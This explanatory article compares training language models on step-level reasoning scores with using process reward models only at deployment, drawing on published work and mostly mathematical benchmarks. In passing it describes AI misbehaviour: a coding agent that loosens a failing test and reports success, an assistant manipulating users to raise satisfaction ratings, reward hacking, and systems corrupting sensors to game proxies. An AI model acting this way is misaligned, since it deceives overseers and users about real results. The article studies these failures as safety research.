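# Checking reasoning steps at deployment instead of training on them

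## Two places to use a step checker

Large language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which people and other programs can read, before giving an answer or taking an action. A step checker is anything that scores those steps. It can be a model built for the purpose, a general language model with a suitable prompt, or the reasoning model reviewing its own work.

A developer can use a step checker's scores as a reward during training, which changes the reasoning model in whatever way earns higher scores. In deployment-only checking, the developer uses the scores only after training, to pick among the model's attempts, reject some of them, or steer one still in progress. This affects what reaches the user but doesn't change the model. Researchers first argued for supervising steps largely as a way to train models, partly on safety grounds, but developers have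 since trained their reasoning models mainly on final results. It is an open question how much a checker added after training can deliver the benefits those researchers expected, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

### A right answer with a wrong step

The policy is the model that produces the reasoning, answers or actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Suppose a policy gets this problem: a school is taking 7 classes of 24 pupils, and 9 teachers, on a trip in buses with 50 seats each; how many buses does it need? The policy writes:

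1. 7 × 24 = 168 pupils.
2. 168 + 9 = 187 people.
3. 187 / 50 = 3.74, so the school needs 4 buses.

Four buses is the correct answer, but step 2 is wrong because the total is 177. The error doesn't change the answer here, since 177 / 50 = 3.54 also rounds up to 4. With 60-seat buses, the school would need only 3, and the same error would have produced a wrong answer. Step 3 is valid because it follows from the line above it.

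Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a typical version. For each question the algorithm samples a group of attempts (16 in DeepSeek's runs), gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and converts the reward into an "advantage":

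*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With four attempts, two right and two wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The right attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if the bus solution is one of the right attempts, training makes all of it more likely, including the claim that 168 + 9 = 187. Over many problems, bad addition loses more reward than it gains, so outcome training discourages it on average, but only to the extent that the errors change final answers.

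Step-level training, which the literature often calls process supervision, rewards or penalises the policy's individual steps, and would give the three lines above something like 1, 0, 1. A process reward model (PRM) produces such scores for each step or partial solution. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts only whether the final result is correct. Trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, as in the bus example.

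### The case for training on steps

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made an early safety case for supervising steps. Ought placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise every part of a system against a final measure. At the other, they break the task into pieces that a person can understand and supervise each one directly. Ought's example of the second approach is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no run of similar telescopes to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

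Ought gave two reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. The first concerned capability. Outcome data for government policy or for forecasts that span decades is hard or even impossible to get, so developers have to supervise the reasoning. The second concerned safety. Nobody can write down an objective like "cause no side effects that people would dislike if they understood them", so developers use proxies, which do not fully separate what is good from what seems good. For a capable enough system, compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution may be an easier way to raise the proxy than doing the work. If developers never optimise for the outcome measure, the system has no incentive to game it, which Ought called "safety by construction".

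A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made a similar case for the written reasoning of a single language model. OpenAI argued that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, and makes interpretable reasoning more likely. It also appeared to have a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning the safer method also performed better. OpenAI said it did not know how broadly the results would hold outside mathematics.

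These arguments contain three promises that can come apart.

One reason to train a policy with a step checker is that the policy should stop reaching right answers through faulty steps if every step has to pass inspection. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) noted in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind OpenAI's statement, that outcome-trained models regularly reach right answers this way in logical reasoning.

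Another is that multi-step gaming should earn no reward. A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass might open the test file, loosen the check, run the tests and report success. Outcome training on passing tests rewards the whole sequence, so it reinforces loosening the check because the test later passed. A reviewer who judges each edit on its merits, and gives no credit for the later pass, has no reason to reward that edit.

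If people can follow a model's reasoning steps, they can also notice a bad plan and stop it before the model acts on it. Ought envisioned something similar for its ideal system, in which one component would evaluate proposed changes and catch errors before they mattered.

The support for these claims was weaker than their confident wording suggests. Ought was describing systems made of separately understandable parts, with limited black-box computation inside each. Its "safety by construction" does not automatically apply to a single large network that writes approved-looking steps. In OpenAI's experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on step labels but kept the solution-writing model fixed, and used the reward models only to choose among its solutions. They therefore did not measure the safety benefits they argued would come from training the solution-writing model on step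 feedback. The best-known evidence for process supervision thus came from checking steps only at deployment.

### Why developers train on outcomes anyway

Ought expected this, and conceded in its essay that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one metric and had beaten structured systems in vision and language processing. When Ought posted the essay on the Alignment Forum, a commenter doubted that systems would stay process-based, because whoever maintained them would be under strong pressure to optimise them for the final metric.

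DeepSeek later trained a model called R1-Zero with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning inside the designated tags. To check the result, a simple rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the program against test cases. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%. Checking answers this way takes almost no effort. Judging steps is slower. Lightman and colleagues found no simple way to automate it and relied on human labellers, who supplied about 800,000 step labels.

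In practice, outcome training rarely rewards only the outcome. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. The reward depended on the form of the reasoning, not on whether any step was correct.

DeepSeek also tried PRMs, and its report discusses them in an appendix on unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons for dropping them from training:

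- It is difficult to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is difficult to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automated labelling may not be good enough, and manual labelling does not scale.
- A PRM in the training loop "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the policy gets high scores in ways the designers did not want. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline.

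In the same passage, DeepSeek says that PRMs are good at reranking a model's top responses and assisting guided search, but that these advantages were small compared with the computational overhead during large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also says that tree search, which explores many partial solutions using a model that estimates their value, can improve performance at inference. However, it struggled to make the policy improve repeatedly by learning from its own searches. The passage on PRMs gives no figures, and DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not show that these methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

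Some of these objections also apply at deployment. If nobody can say where a step begins or whether it is right, a checker has that problem there too. Reward hacking, however, builds up during training as the policy changes in response to the checker's scores. DeepSeek found that longer training against a different learned reward, a model of human preferences, could lead to hacking, so it used that reward only for the final 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's last stage. Once training has ended, a policy cannot learn to exploit its checker, although choosing the highest-scoring of a great many attempts may still favour ones that the checker scores too highly.

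DeepSeek later put a judge of reasoning back into the training loop for mathematical proofs, where matching a final answer is not enough. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs, and a second layer of verification to reduce the number of false flaws the verifier reported. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work.

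According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for its general models wherever a task is easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained judges attempts against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to solve. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialist models into one by training a student to match their word-by-word probabilities on text the student has written. The student gets feedback at every word, but that feedback measures agreement with a specialist, not whether a step is valid. DeepSeek also checks reasoning after training. In its formal mathematics setup that uses the most compute, the model drafts solutions in ordinary language, self-verification filters them, and the drafts that pass guide an agent that writes a machine-checkable proof.

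MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disagrees more openly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) calls outcome rewards insufficient for agents whose records run to 192,000 tokens (word fragments) and thousands of actions, because a single result at the end says too little about which actions helped. MiniMax's reward at each step *t* is therefore a sum:

*r*ₜ = α · process reward + β · speed reward + performance reward

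The process part penalises language mixing and badly formatted tool calls, and rewards "well-structured" intermediate reasoning. This is step-level training, but most of the criteria MiniMax lists are about form, and a well-structured step can still be false.

So outcome training dominates where results are easy to check, and developers use other signals elsewhere. These reports come from only two companies, and practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may differ.

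### The compromise

Deployment-only checking trains the policy on outcomes and uses the step checker only after training. Outcome training sets the policy's parameters, θ, to maximise the expected reward, which depends only on the final result. The developer then freezes θ. When a user submits a problem, the checker gives each step a score, *s*ₜ, based on the problem and the steps so far, and a fixed rule uses the scores to choose, reject or steer attempts. The developer never uses these scores to update θ, but can train the checker on labelled attempts from the policy, as OpenAI did.

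Developers can easily break this condition by accident. In one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek sampled many solutions, kept the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them. If a step checker decides which solutions are good, its judgments affect θ even though no one used its score as a reward. MiniMax does something close to this when it uses rubric scores to decide which reasoning traces to include in its training data. A company also breaks this condition if it collects checker-approved answers from a deployed system and trains its next model on them.

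A checker improves reliability if the same policy gets more final results right with it than without it, using similar compute. The comparison has to include majority voting, which samples many attempts and returns the most common answer. Majority voting needs no checker, and it raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. An agent that sends emails or deletes files needs a stricter test, because it cannot undo a bad attempt and sample another.

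Sound reasoning requires lower trace error among the answers that users receive. Higher accuracy doesn't show this, because a checker could select more correct answers while missing errors like the one in the bus problem. A comparison with a policy that had step-level training is a more demanding test.

A checker would achieve a modest success against gaming if it stopped gamed results from reaching the user or taking effect. Ought's promise was stronger, because it concerned what training rewards. To meet it, the policy would have to be no more prone to multi-step gaming than it would have been after step-level training, even in the attempts that the checker rejects.

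For inspection, the written reasoning has to let an observer predict or detect what the model is doing, which researchers call monitorability. The warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a simple test of whether a reader can use the reasoning, in which a second model receives the question and the reasoning chain and has to predict the answer. The bus solution would probably pass, since anyone who follows its steps arrives at 4 despite the wrong sum.

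## What a step score measures

Two checkers can both be called PRMs and still give very different scores to the bus solution's second line, 168 + 9 = 187. One that estimates whether the line is correct gives it a low score, while one that estimates whether the solution will end in the right answer gives it a high score, because nearly every continuation divides 187 by 50 and rounds up to 4.

Step validity is whether a step is correct given what precedes it. With *q* for the problem and *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ for the steps so far:

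validity(*s*ₜ) = 1 if *s*ₜ is correct given *q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, and 0 otherwise

Step value is the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct result if the policy, π, continues from it:

*V*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ; π) = Pr(π reaches a correct result, given *q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

The wrong sum has a validity of 0 and a value close to 1. A correct step can also have a low value. Suppose the policy had followed its first line with the correct step "168 / 50 = 3.36, so the pupils alone need 4 buses". If the policy then adds a fifth bus for the teachers nine times out of ten, this step has a value of only 0.1. For a policy that reliably puts the teachers in the 32 empty seats on the fourth bus, the same step would have a value near 1. Unlike its validity, a step's value depends on which model continues the text as well as on the text itself.

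Validity is hard to define after a mistake. Line 3 of the bus solution follows from line 2 but uses its false total, so people could reasonably disagree about whether line 3 is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which describes a way to train PRMs, avoids this problem by labelling partial solutions instead of single steps. Once a partial solution contains an error, every continuation of it counts as wrong. But value can rise again after an error, because a policy that corrects the error three lines later may still be very likely to reach the right answer.

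### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to build a validity checker is to have people label steps. For PRM800K, the dataset behind OpenAI's experiment, Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for instance technically valid but a poor suggestion). They used labels only up to the first incorrect step. The 800,000 labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on them predicts a label at the end of each step, so its score is roughly the probability that a labeller would accept the step. The score mostly measures validity, but it also partly reflects whether the step is useful, because labellers had to judge whether it was "reasonable".

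Lightman and colleagues favoured solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. This made good use of expensive labelling, but it probably left few examples like the bus solution.

Labelling rules can also mix validity and value. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first "major mistake" in each solution, meaning the first step that either stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The first condition concerns validity, and the second is closer to value.

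Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaced the labellers with sampling. A model finishes the partial solution *K* times, and each of these continuations is called a rollout. The label then comes from counting:

- soft label = number of rollouts that reach the correct answer / *K*
- hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

These labels estimate a step's value, which is the chance that the completing model will reach the right answer from that step. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on them therefore estimates value too, which can differ a good deal from whether the step is correct. The false sum in the bus solution, for example, would get a label of 1. Hard labels also overrate weak steps, because a single successful rollout makes the label positive. With eight rollouts, a step with a value of 0.1 gets a positive label 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% of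 the time.

Another kind of checker writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. Developers can prompt a general language model to do this or train one to do it. For example, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a critic to check four things about each step: whether it fits the earlier steps, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether its own logic and arithmetic are correct, and whether it still helps solve the problem. The critic sees the later steps because reasoning models often explore and backtrack, and a detour can look like an error until the solution returns from it. Without the later steps, the critic located the first error correctly in only 49.2% of cases and put it in the wrong place in 37.6%. With them, it misplaced the error in 15.7% of cases. However, this critic cannot score a step until the policy has finished the attempt.

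The meaning of a judge's verdict depends on its training labels, even when the judge writes a critique of the step. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason in writing about each step, using step labels based on verified final answers. Such a judge may learn to predict whether the final answer will be correct while writing what reads as an assessment of the step.

Finally, the policy can judge its own work, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the error. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had two reasoning models grade 64 of their own attempts at each problem in a set of competition problems. On one hard olympiad problem, Alibaba's QwQ-32B approved 55 of its attempts, of which 2 were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its attempts at the same problem, and 10 were correct.

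### How much of the outcome is in a step score

In grade-school mathematics, a model trained only on final answers judged steps fairly well, even though validity and value are different. Uesato and colleagues had an outcome reward model (ORM) make a prediction after each step. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than checking the final answer by working it out internally.

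Part of the gap may arise because outcome labels mark every step of a failed solution "incorrect", including the sound steps before the mistake. A model given only those steps cannot predict that a mistake will follow. Even so, 85% agreement means the ORM had learned something close to step checking without any step labels.

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising this beyond mathematics. In mathematics an incorrect step rarely leads to the correct answer, so predicting the outcome and checking the steps are nearly the same task. In other domains bad behaviour can improve the measured result. Their example is an assistant that manipulates its users, who then report higher satisfaction. An outcome reward model trained on those reports would tend to score the manipulation highly.

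Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, approached the relationship mathematically. They proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal PRM. DeepSeek's "advantage" compared whole attempts with one another, but here the advantage of a step is how much better it is than the policy's average next step. When each step simply adds text and the only reward comes at the end, this equals the change in value that the step brings:

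*A*(*s*ₜ) = *V*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ; μ) − *V*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁; μ)

Here μ is the policy whose chances of success define the values. It can be a different policy from the one in training. Adding up the advantages over a whole solution makes all the intermediate values cancel:

*A*(*s*₁) + … + *A*(*s*_T) = *R* − *V*(*q*; μ)

*R* is the final result, 1 or 0, and *V*(*q*; μ) is μ's chance of success before the first step. That chance is the same for every attempt at the problem, so a policy that maximises total advantage also maximises correct results. The general proof covers settings where actions have random effects. It also shows that an approximate advantage function works, with a loss that grows with the estimation error and the number of steps.

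Suppose μ's chance of solving the bus problem is 0.8 at the start, 0.9 after the first line, still 0.9 after the false sum, and 1 at the end. The three lines score 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2, the overall rise from 0.8 to 1. The false sum isn't penalized because it leaves μ's chance unchanged.

So "optimal" in this theorem means optimal for getting good outcomes. Jia and colleagues assume that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so an error that leaves the outcome unchanged is not penalized. An advantage-based PRM is useful for locating the steps that help or hurt, but it is not an independent check on the outcome measure. If that measure is passing tests, a step in which a coding agent loosens a test has a large positive advantage. This matters for an experiment covered later, in which approval based on rollouts brought gaming back.

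Jia and colleagues also proved that using value itself as the step reward can fail. They constructed a case in which the policy that maximises the sum of Q-values (the expected final reward after taking a given step) falls short of the best achievable reward by at least a third, on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen because Q-values do not cancel when added up, as step-to-step changes in value do. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate Q-values, so using them directly as training rewards can fail in the same way.

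Changes in value can also reveal errors at deployment. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies each step by how much a reward model's score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one. This can catch errors that make a correct final answer less likely, but a step can be wrong, as in 168 + 9 = 187, without lowering the score.

### How well checkers find errors

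ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests validity. A checker receives a solution to a mathematics problem and has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Human experts supplied the correct responses, and the problems range from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on solutions with an error and *b* on solutions without one:

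F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A checker that approves everything has *a* = 0 and scores 0, however many sound solutions it approves.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this test in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* to compare PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. The PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions scored 40.1, and the one trained on the same solutions labelled by a prompted language model scored 46.5. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, although that dataset had only about 264,000 samples after they removed overlap with the test. On the hardest problem set, the PRM trained on rollout labels found the error in 12% of flawed solutions, compared with 30% for the one trained on human labels.

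The order reversed when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the PRMs to choose among eight attempts at a problem. Rollout labels gave the highest accuracy and human labels the lowest, though the gap was only one percentage point. These results fit the difference between value and validity, because choosing right answers is a different skill from finding wrong steps. They also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that those PRMs had shifted towards scoring outcomes.

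To fix this, they kept only the training solutions on which rollouts and a prompted language model agreed about where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. They then released a 72-billion-parameter PRM that scores 78.3, the best result for a dedicated PRM in Feng and colleagues' comparison. But Feng and colleagues got better results just by prompting general reasoning models to act as critics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for newer models.

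| Checker | How it judges | ProcessBench F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B PRM, rollout labels | Scores each step | 40.1 | Zhang, Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen 7B PRM, human labels | Scores each step | 56.5 | Zhang, Zheng and colleagues |
| GPRM-14B | Writes a critique, trained to do so | 75.8 | Zhang, Jiao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scores each step | 78.3 | Feng and colleagues |
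| GPT-5.5, extended thinking | Prompted critic | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted critic | 83.5 | Feng and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted critic | 83.7 | Feng and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, extended thinking | Prompted critic | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 87.9 | Feng and colleagues |

These figures come from separate papers, so differences of a few points mean little, but the larger gaps are harder to dismiss. Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on final answers teaches a model to judge steps, even without step labels. Size alone does not explain the result, because QwQ-32B has fewer than half the parameters of the best dedicated PRM. Reasoning before the verdict may explain some of it, since GPT-5.5 scores only 72.7 without extended thinking. Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcomes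 and tested it along the way, which gives better evidence for their conclusion. The model's ProcessBench score rose along with its problem-solving accuracy, and often rose sooner.

Outcome training can therefore produce a good step checker as well as a good policy. But a model tends to check solutions less accurately when it can't solve the problem itself, so a policy that checks its own work is less reliable on the problems where it most needs checking. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 judged about 82% of ProcessBench solutions correctly when it could solve the problem, and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, which had no such reinforcement learning, the figures were 73% and 31%.

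Everything above concerns mathematics. Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, and three annotators looked for the first error in each. Gemini-3.8-flash, the best model they tested, scored 84.4 on ProcessBench but 64.4 on LSR-Ben. The 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 to 37.4. VersaPRM, whose training data extended beyond mathematics, scored only 34.1 on LSR-Ben, but it is a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters.

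PRMs and general models also erred in different ways. On solutions with an error, the four best PRMs missed it 53% of the time on average and flagged an earlier, sound step 23% of the time. The four best general models missed it 27% of the time and flagged an earlier, sound step 29% of the time. GPT-5.5 without extended thinking flagged a sound step before the real error in 42% of flawed solutions. A developer who uses a PRM to reject bad reasoning can expect many errors to pass, while a prompted general model will also reject a good deal of sound work.

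The evidence for agents is thinner. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained critic, without adapting it, on failed attempts at household, shopping and general-assistant tasks. It identified the earliest wrong step in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1. The critic's training in mathematics did transfer to these tasks, but it still missed the earliest wrong step in nearly half of the cases.

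### Whether the scores work as probabilities

A PRM score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance of something. If a developer only uses the scores to rank attempts, only their order matters. But to reject an answer below a threshold, or to stop an agent, the developer needs to know what 0.9 means in practice.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared PRM scores with success rates measured by rollouts. Their main measure groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate in each group, weighting by group size. When the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average gap was 0.11 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The gap was 0.51 on the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, where the errors were mostly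 overestimates. Overconfidence was generally worse for weaker policies and harder problems.

This comparison treats the score as value, but the PRM learned from labels meant to capture validity. A correct opening line on an AIME problem should score near 1 for validity even if the policy has a 5% chance of solving the problem. Park and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that success depends on the policy, which the PRM does not receive as an input. Their result shows that developers cannot read the scores as chances of success, not that PRMs are overconfident about whether steps are correct.

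Park and colleagues corrected the scores by retraining the PRM's output layer on measured success rates, with low, middle and high estimates for each partial solution. This in effect turned the PRM into a value model, and the average gap on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

The correction matters when a developer uses scores to decide how many attempts to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a 99% chance of at least one correct attempt requires log(0.01) / log(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up. That is 44 attempts for *p* = 0.1 but only 7 for *p* = 0.5, so an overconfident score makes the system sample too few. On MATH500, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached 64.4% accuracy when Park and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per problem and used the PRM to choose among them. When they used uncorrected scores to set the number of attempts, the system sampled about one per problem and accuracy fell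 to 46.7%. With corrected scores, it reached 62.2% using 36% of the attempts needed to sample 64 per problem.

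## Choosing among finished attempts

The simplest way to use a step checker is to let the policy finish several attempts at a problem and have the checker choose one. Accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. Majority voting gets part of the way to that limit without a checker, so a checker has to get closer to be worth the extra resources.

### From step scores to an answer

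Best-of-N works as follows:

1. The policy writes N complete attempts, independently of one another.
2. The checker scores every step of every attempt.
3. A fixed rule turns each attempt's step scores into a single score.
4. The system returns the attempt with the highest score.

Developers mostly use one of three rules to combine the step scores *p*₁, …, *p*_T:

- product: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T
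- minimum: the smallest of *p*₁, …, *p*_T
- last step: *p*_T

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. The last-step rule uses only the final score, which makes sense only if that score already takes the earlier steps into account.

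The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose attempt A has six steps that score 0.9 each, and attempt B has three steps that score 0.95, 0.6 and 0.99.

| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.53 | 0.56 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |

The product favours B, even though B contains the most doubtful step, because each extra step lowers A's score a little. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), an audit of such rules, notes that this length bias was already well known from other work on scoring sequences. The choice made little difference in OpenAI's experiment, where Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

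The best rule for combining step scores depends on whether the checker estimates validity or value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the last step's score may suit PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum may suit PRMs trained on human or model judgments. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) similarly found that the minimum worked best for an ordinary PRM and the last step's score for a checker that behaves like a value model. This is expected from the definitions, since a solution's last step can be valid even if its second step is wrong.

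Score-weighted voting uses the same scores but chooses an answer instead of an attempt. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which each answer *a* receives the total score of the attempts that reached it:

*V*(*a*) = sum of the scores of all attempts whose final answer is *a*

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the attempts that reach each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Majority voting is the special case in which every attempt scores 1. Suppose five attempts at the bus problem give "4 buses" with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and "5 buses" with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Best-of-N returns 5 because the highest-scoring attempt, at 0.9, gave that answer. Weighted voting returns 4, by 1.7 to 1.2.

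*SCAN* reports better results from weighted voting than from best-of-N with the same PRM, but Lightman and colleagues found that weighted voting did not noticeably improve on their best-of-N results. Voting also requires answers that can match, and two proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same text, so a system that writes proofs has to compare them in some other way.

### When right attempts are rare

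Even a fairly accurate checker can approve mostly wrong attempts if the policy seldom gets the problem right. Let *b* be the share of attempts that are right, *t* the share of right attempts that the checker passes, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that it passes. Then:

share of passed attempts that are right = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A checker might pass 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, the correct attempts it passes make up 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of all attempts, and the wrong ones it passes make up 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%, so only 4.5 / 23.5 = 19% of the attempts it passes are correct. If half of all attempts are correct, that share rises to 82%. To reach 82% when only 5% of attempts are correct, the checker would have to pass about 1% of wrong attempts instead of 20%, while still passing 90% of correct ones.

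This happens with real models. Feng and colleagues list twelve hard competition problems on which QwQ-32B judged 64 of its own attempts. Only 18 of the 768 attempts were right. The model approved 6 of the right attempts (33%) and 168 of the wrong ones (22%), so an approved attempt was only slightly more likely to be right than one picked at random. On the problem where it approved 55 attempts, 2 of those were right, which is no better than chance, since 3 of all 64 attempts were right.

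A stronger judge helps but does not remove the problem. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A weaker model had written the proofs, and all of them contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41, an accuracy of 85%, but approved the other seven. Taking the majority of five judgments did not fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare against.

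Best-of-N ranks attempts, so it does not need a pass mark, but it has the same difficulty. If 3 attempts in 64 are right, any of the 61 wrong ones could get the top score. But a checker could also add the most on these problems, because majority voting usually fails when right answers are a small minority.

### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

*Let's Verify Step by Step* is still the best-known evidence that step scores help with this choice. Lightman and colleagues started from the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on mathematical text. They then had it write solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and fine-tuned it on them once so that it would put each step on its own line. They did not train it any further. It wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and a reward model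 picked one for each problem.

The PRM's choices were right on 78.2% of the problems. An ORM did slightly better than majority voting. The PRM clearly beat both at every number of attempts, and its lead grew with more attempts.

The solution-writing model stayed fixed, so the 78.2% reflects checking at deployment alone and is not evidence that training a policy on step scores works. The model also had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test whether a PRM would help a policy that outcome training had already improved.

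The comparison between the PRM and the ORM was not quite fair either, because the two were trained on different solutions and the ORM had about ten times as many. To correct for this, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they trained reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels produced better selectors than outcome labels at every training set size.

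Lightman and colleagues also tested 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each. Choosing with the PRM gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over voting varied widely by exam. It scored 86.7% to voting's 82.2% on Advanced Placement physics, but 53.2% to 32.8% on the AMC 10 and 12, two American mathematics competitions. This fits the idea that a checker helps most when the most common answer is wrong. In one example they selected, the policy solved a trigonometry problem in only about 2 of 1,860 attempts (0.1%), and the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

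### Policies trained on outcomes

Feng and colleagues ran the test that the 2023 paper had left open. They sampled up to 64 attempts at each problem in three competitions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. They scored the attempts with an external checker, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM with the minimum rule, and also had each model score its own attempts. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems solved. Every column but the first uses 64 attempts per problem.

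| Exam (problems) and policy | One attempt | Majority voting | 72B PRM | Policy judges itself | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30), QwQ-32B | 22 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| AIME 2024 (30), DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| AIME 2025 (30), QwQ-32B | 20 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 28 |
| AIME 2025 (30), DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 23 | 23 | 25 | 28 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 (18), QwQ-32B | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
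| Chinese olympiad 2024 (18), DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 16 |

Sampling more attempts helped in every row, but the PRM added nothing beyond the gain from voting. Results were similar with 8, 16 or 32 attempts. Across all 24 combinations of exam, policy and number of attempts, the PRM tied with voting 17 times, did worse 5 times and did better twice.

These exams are small. One problem on a 30-problem exam is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the PRM's two leads and the gains from self-judging amount to one or two problems each. That is too little evidence to support Feng and colleagues' description of self-judging as a consistent improvement. On the Chinese olympiad, QwQ-32B solved one fewer problem with 64 attempts than with 32.

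The last column is more informative. Counting each row separately, majority voting returned a wrong answer in 17 cases where at least one of the 64 attempts was right. The PRM recovered none of these on balance, and self-judging recovered four.

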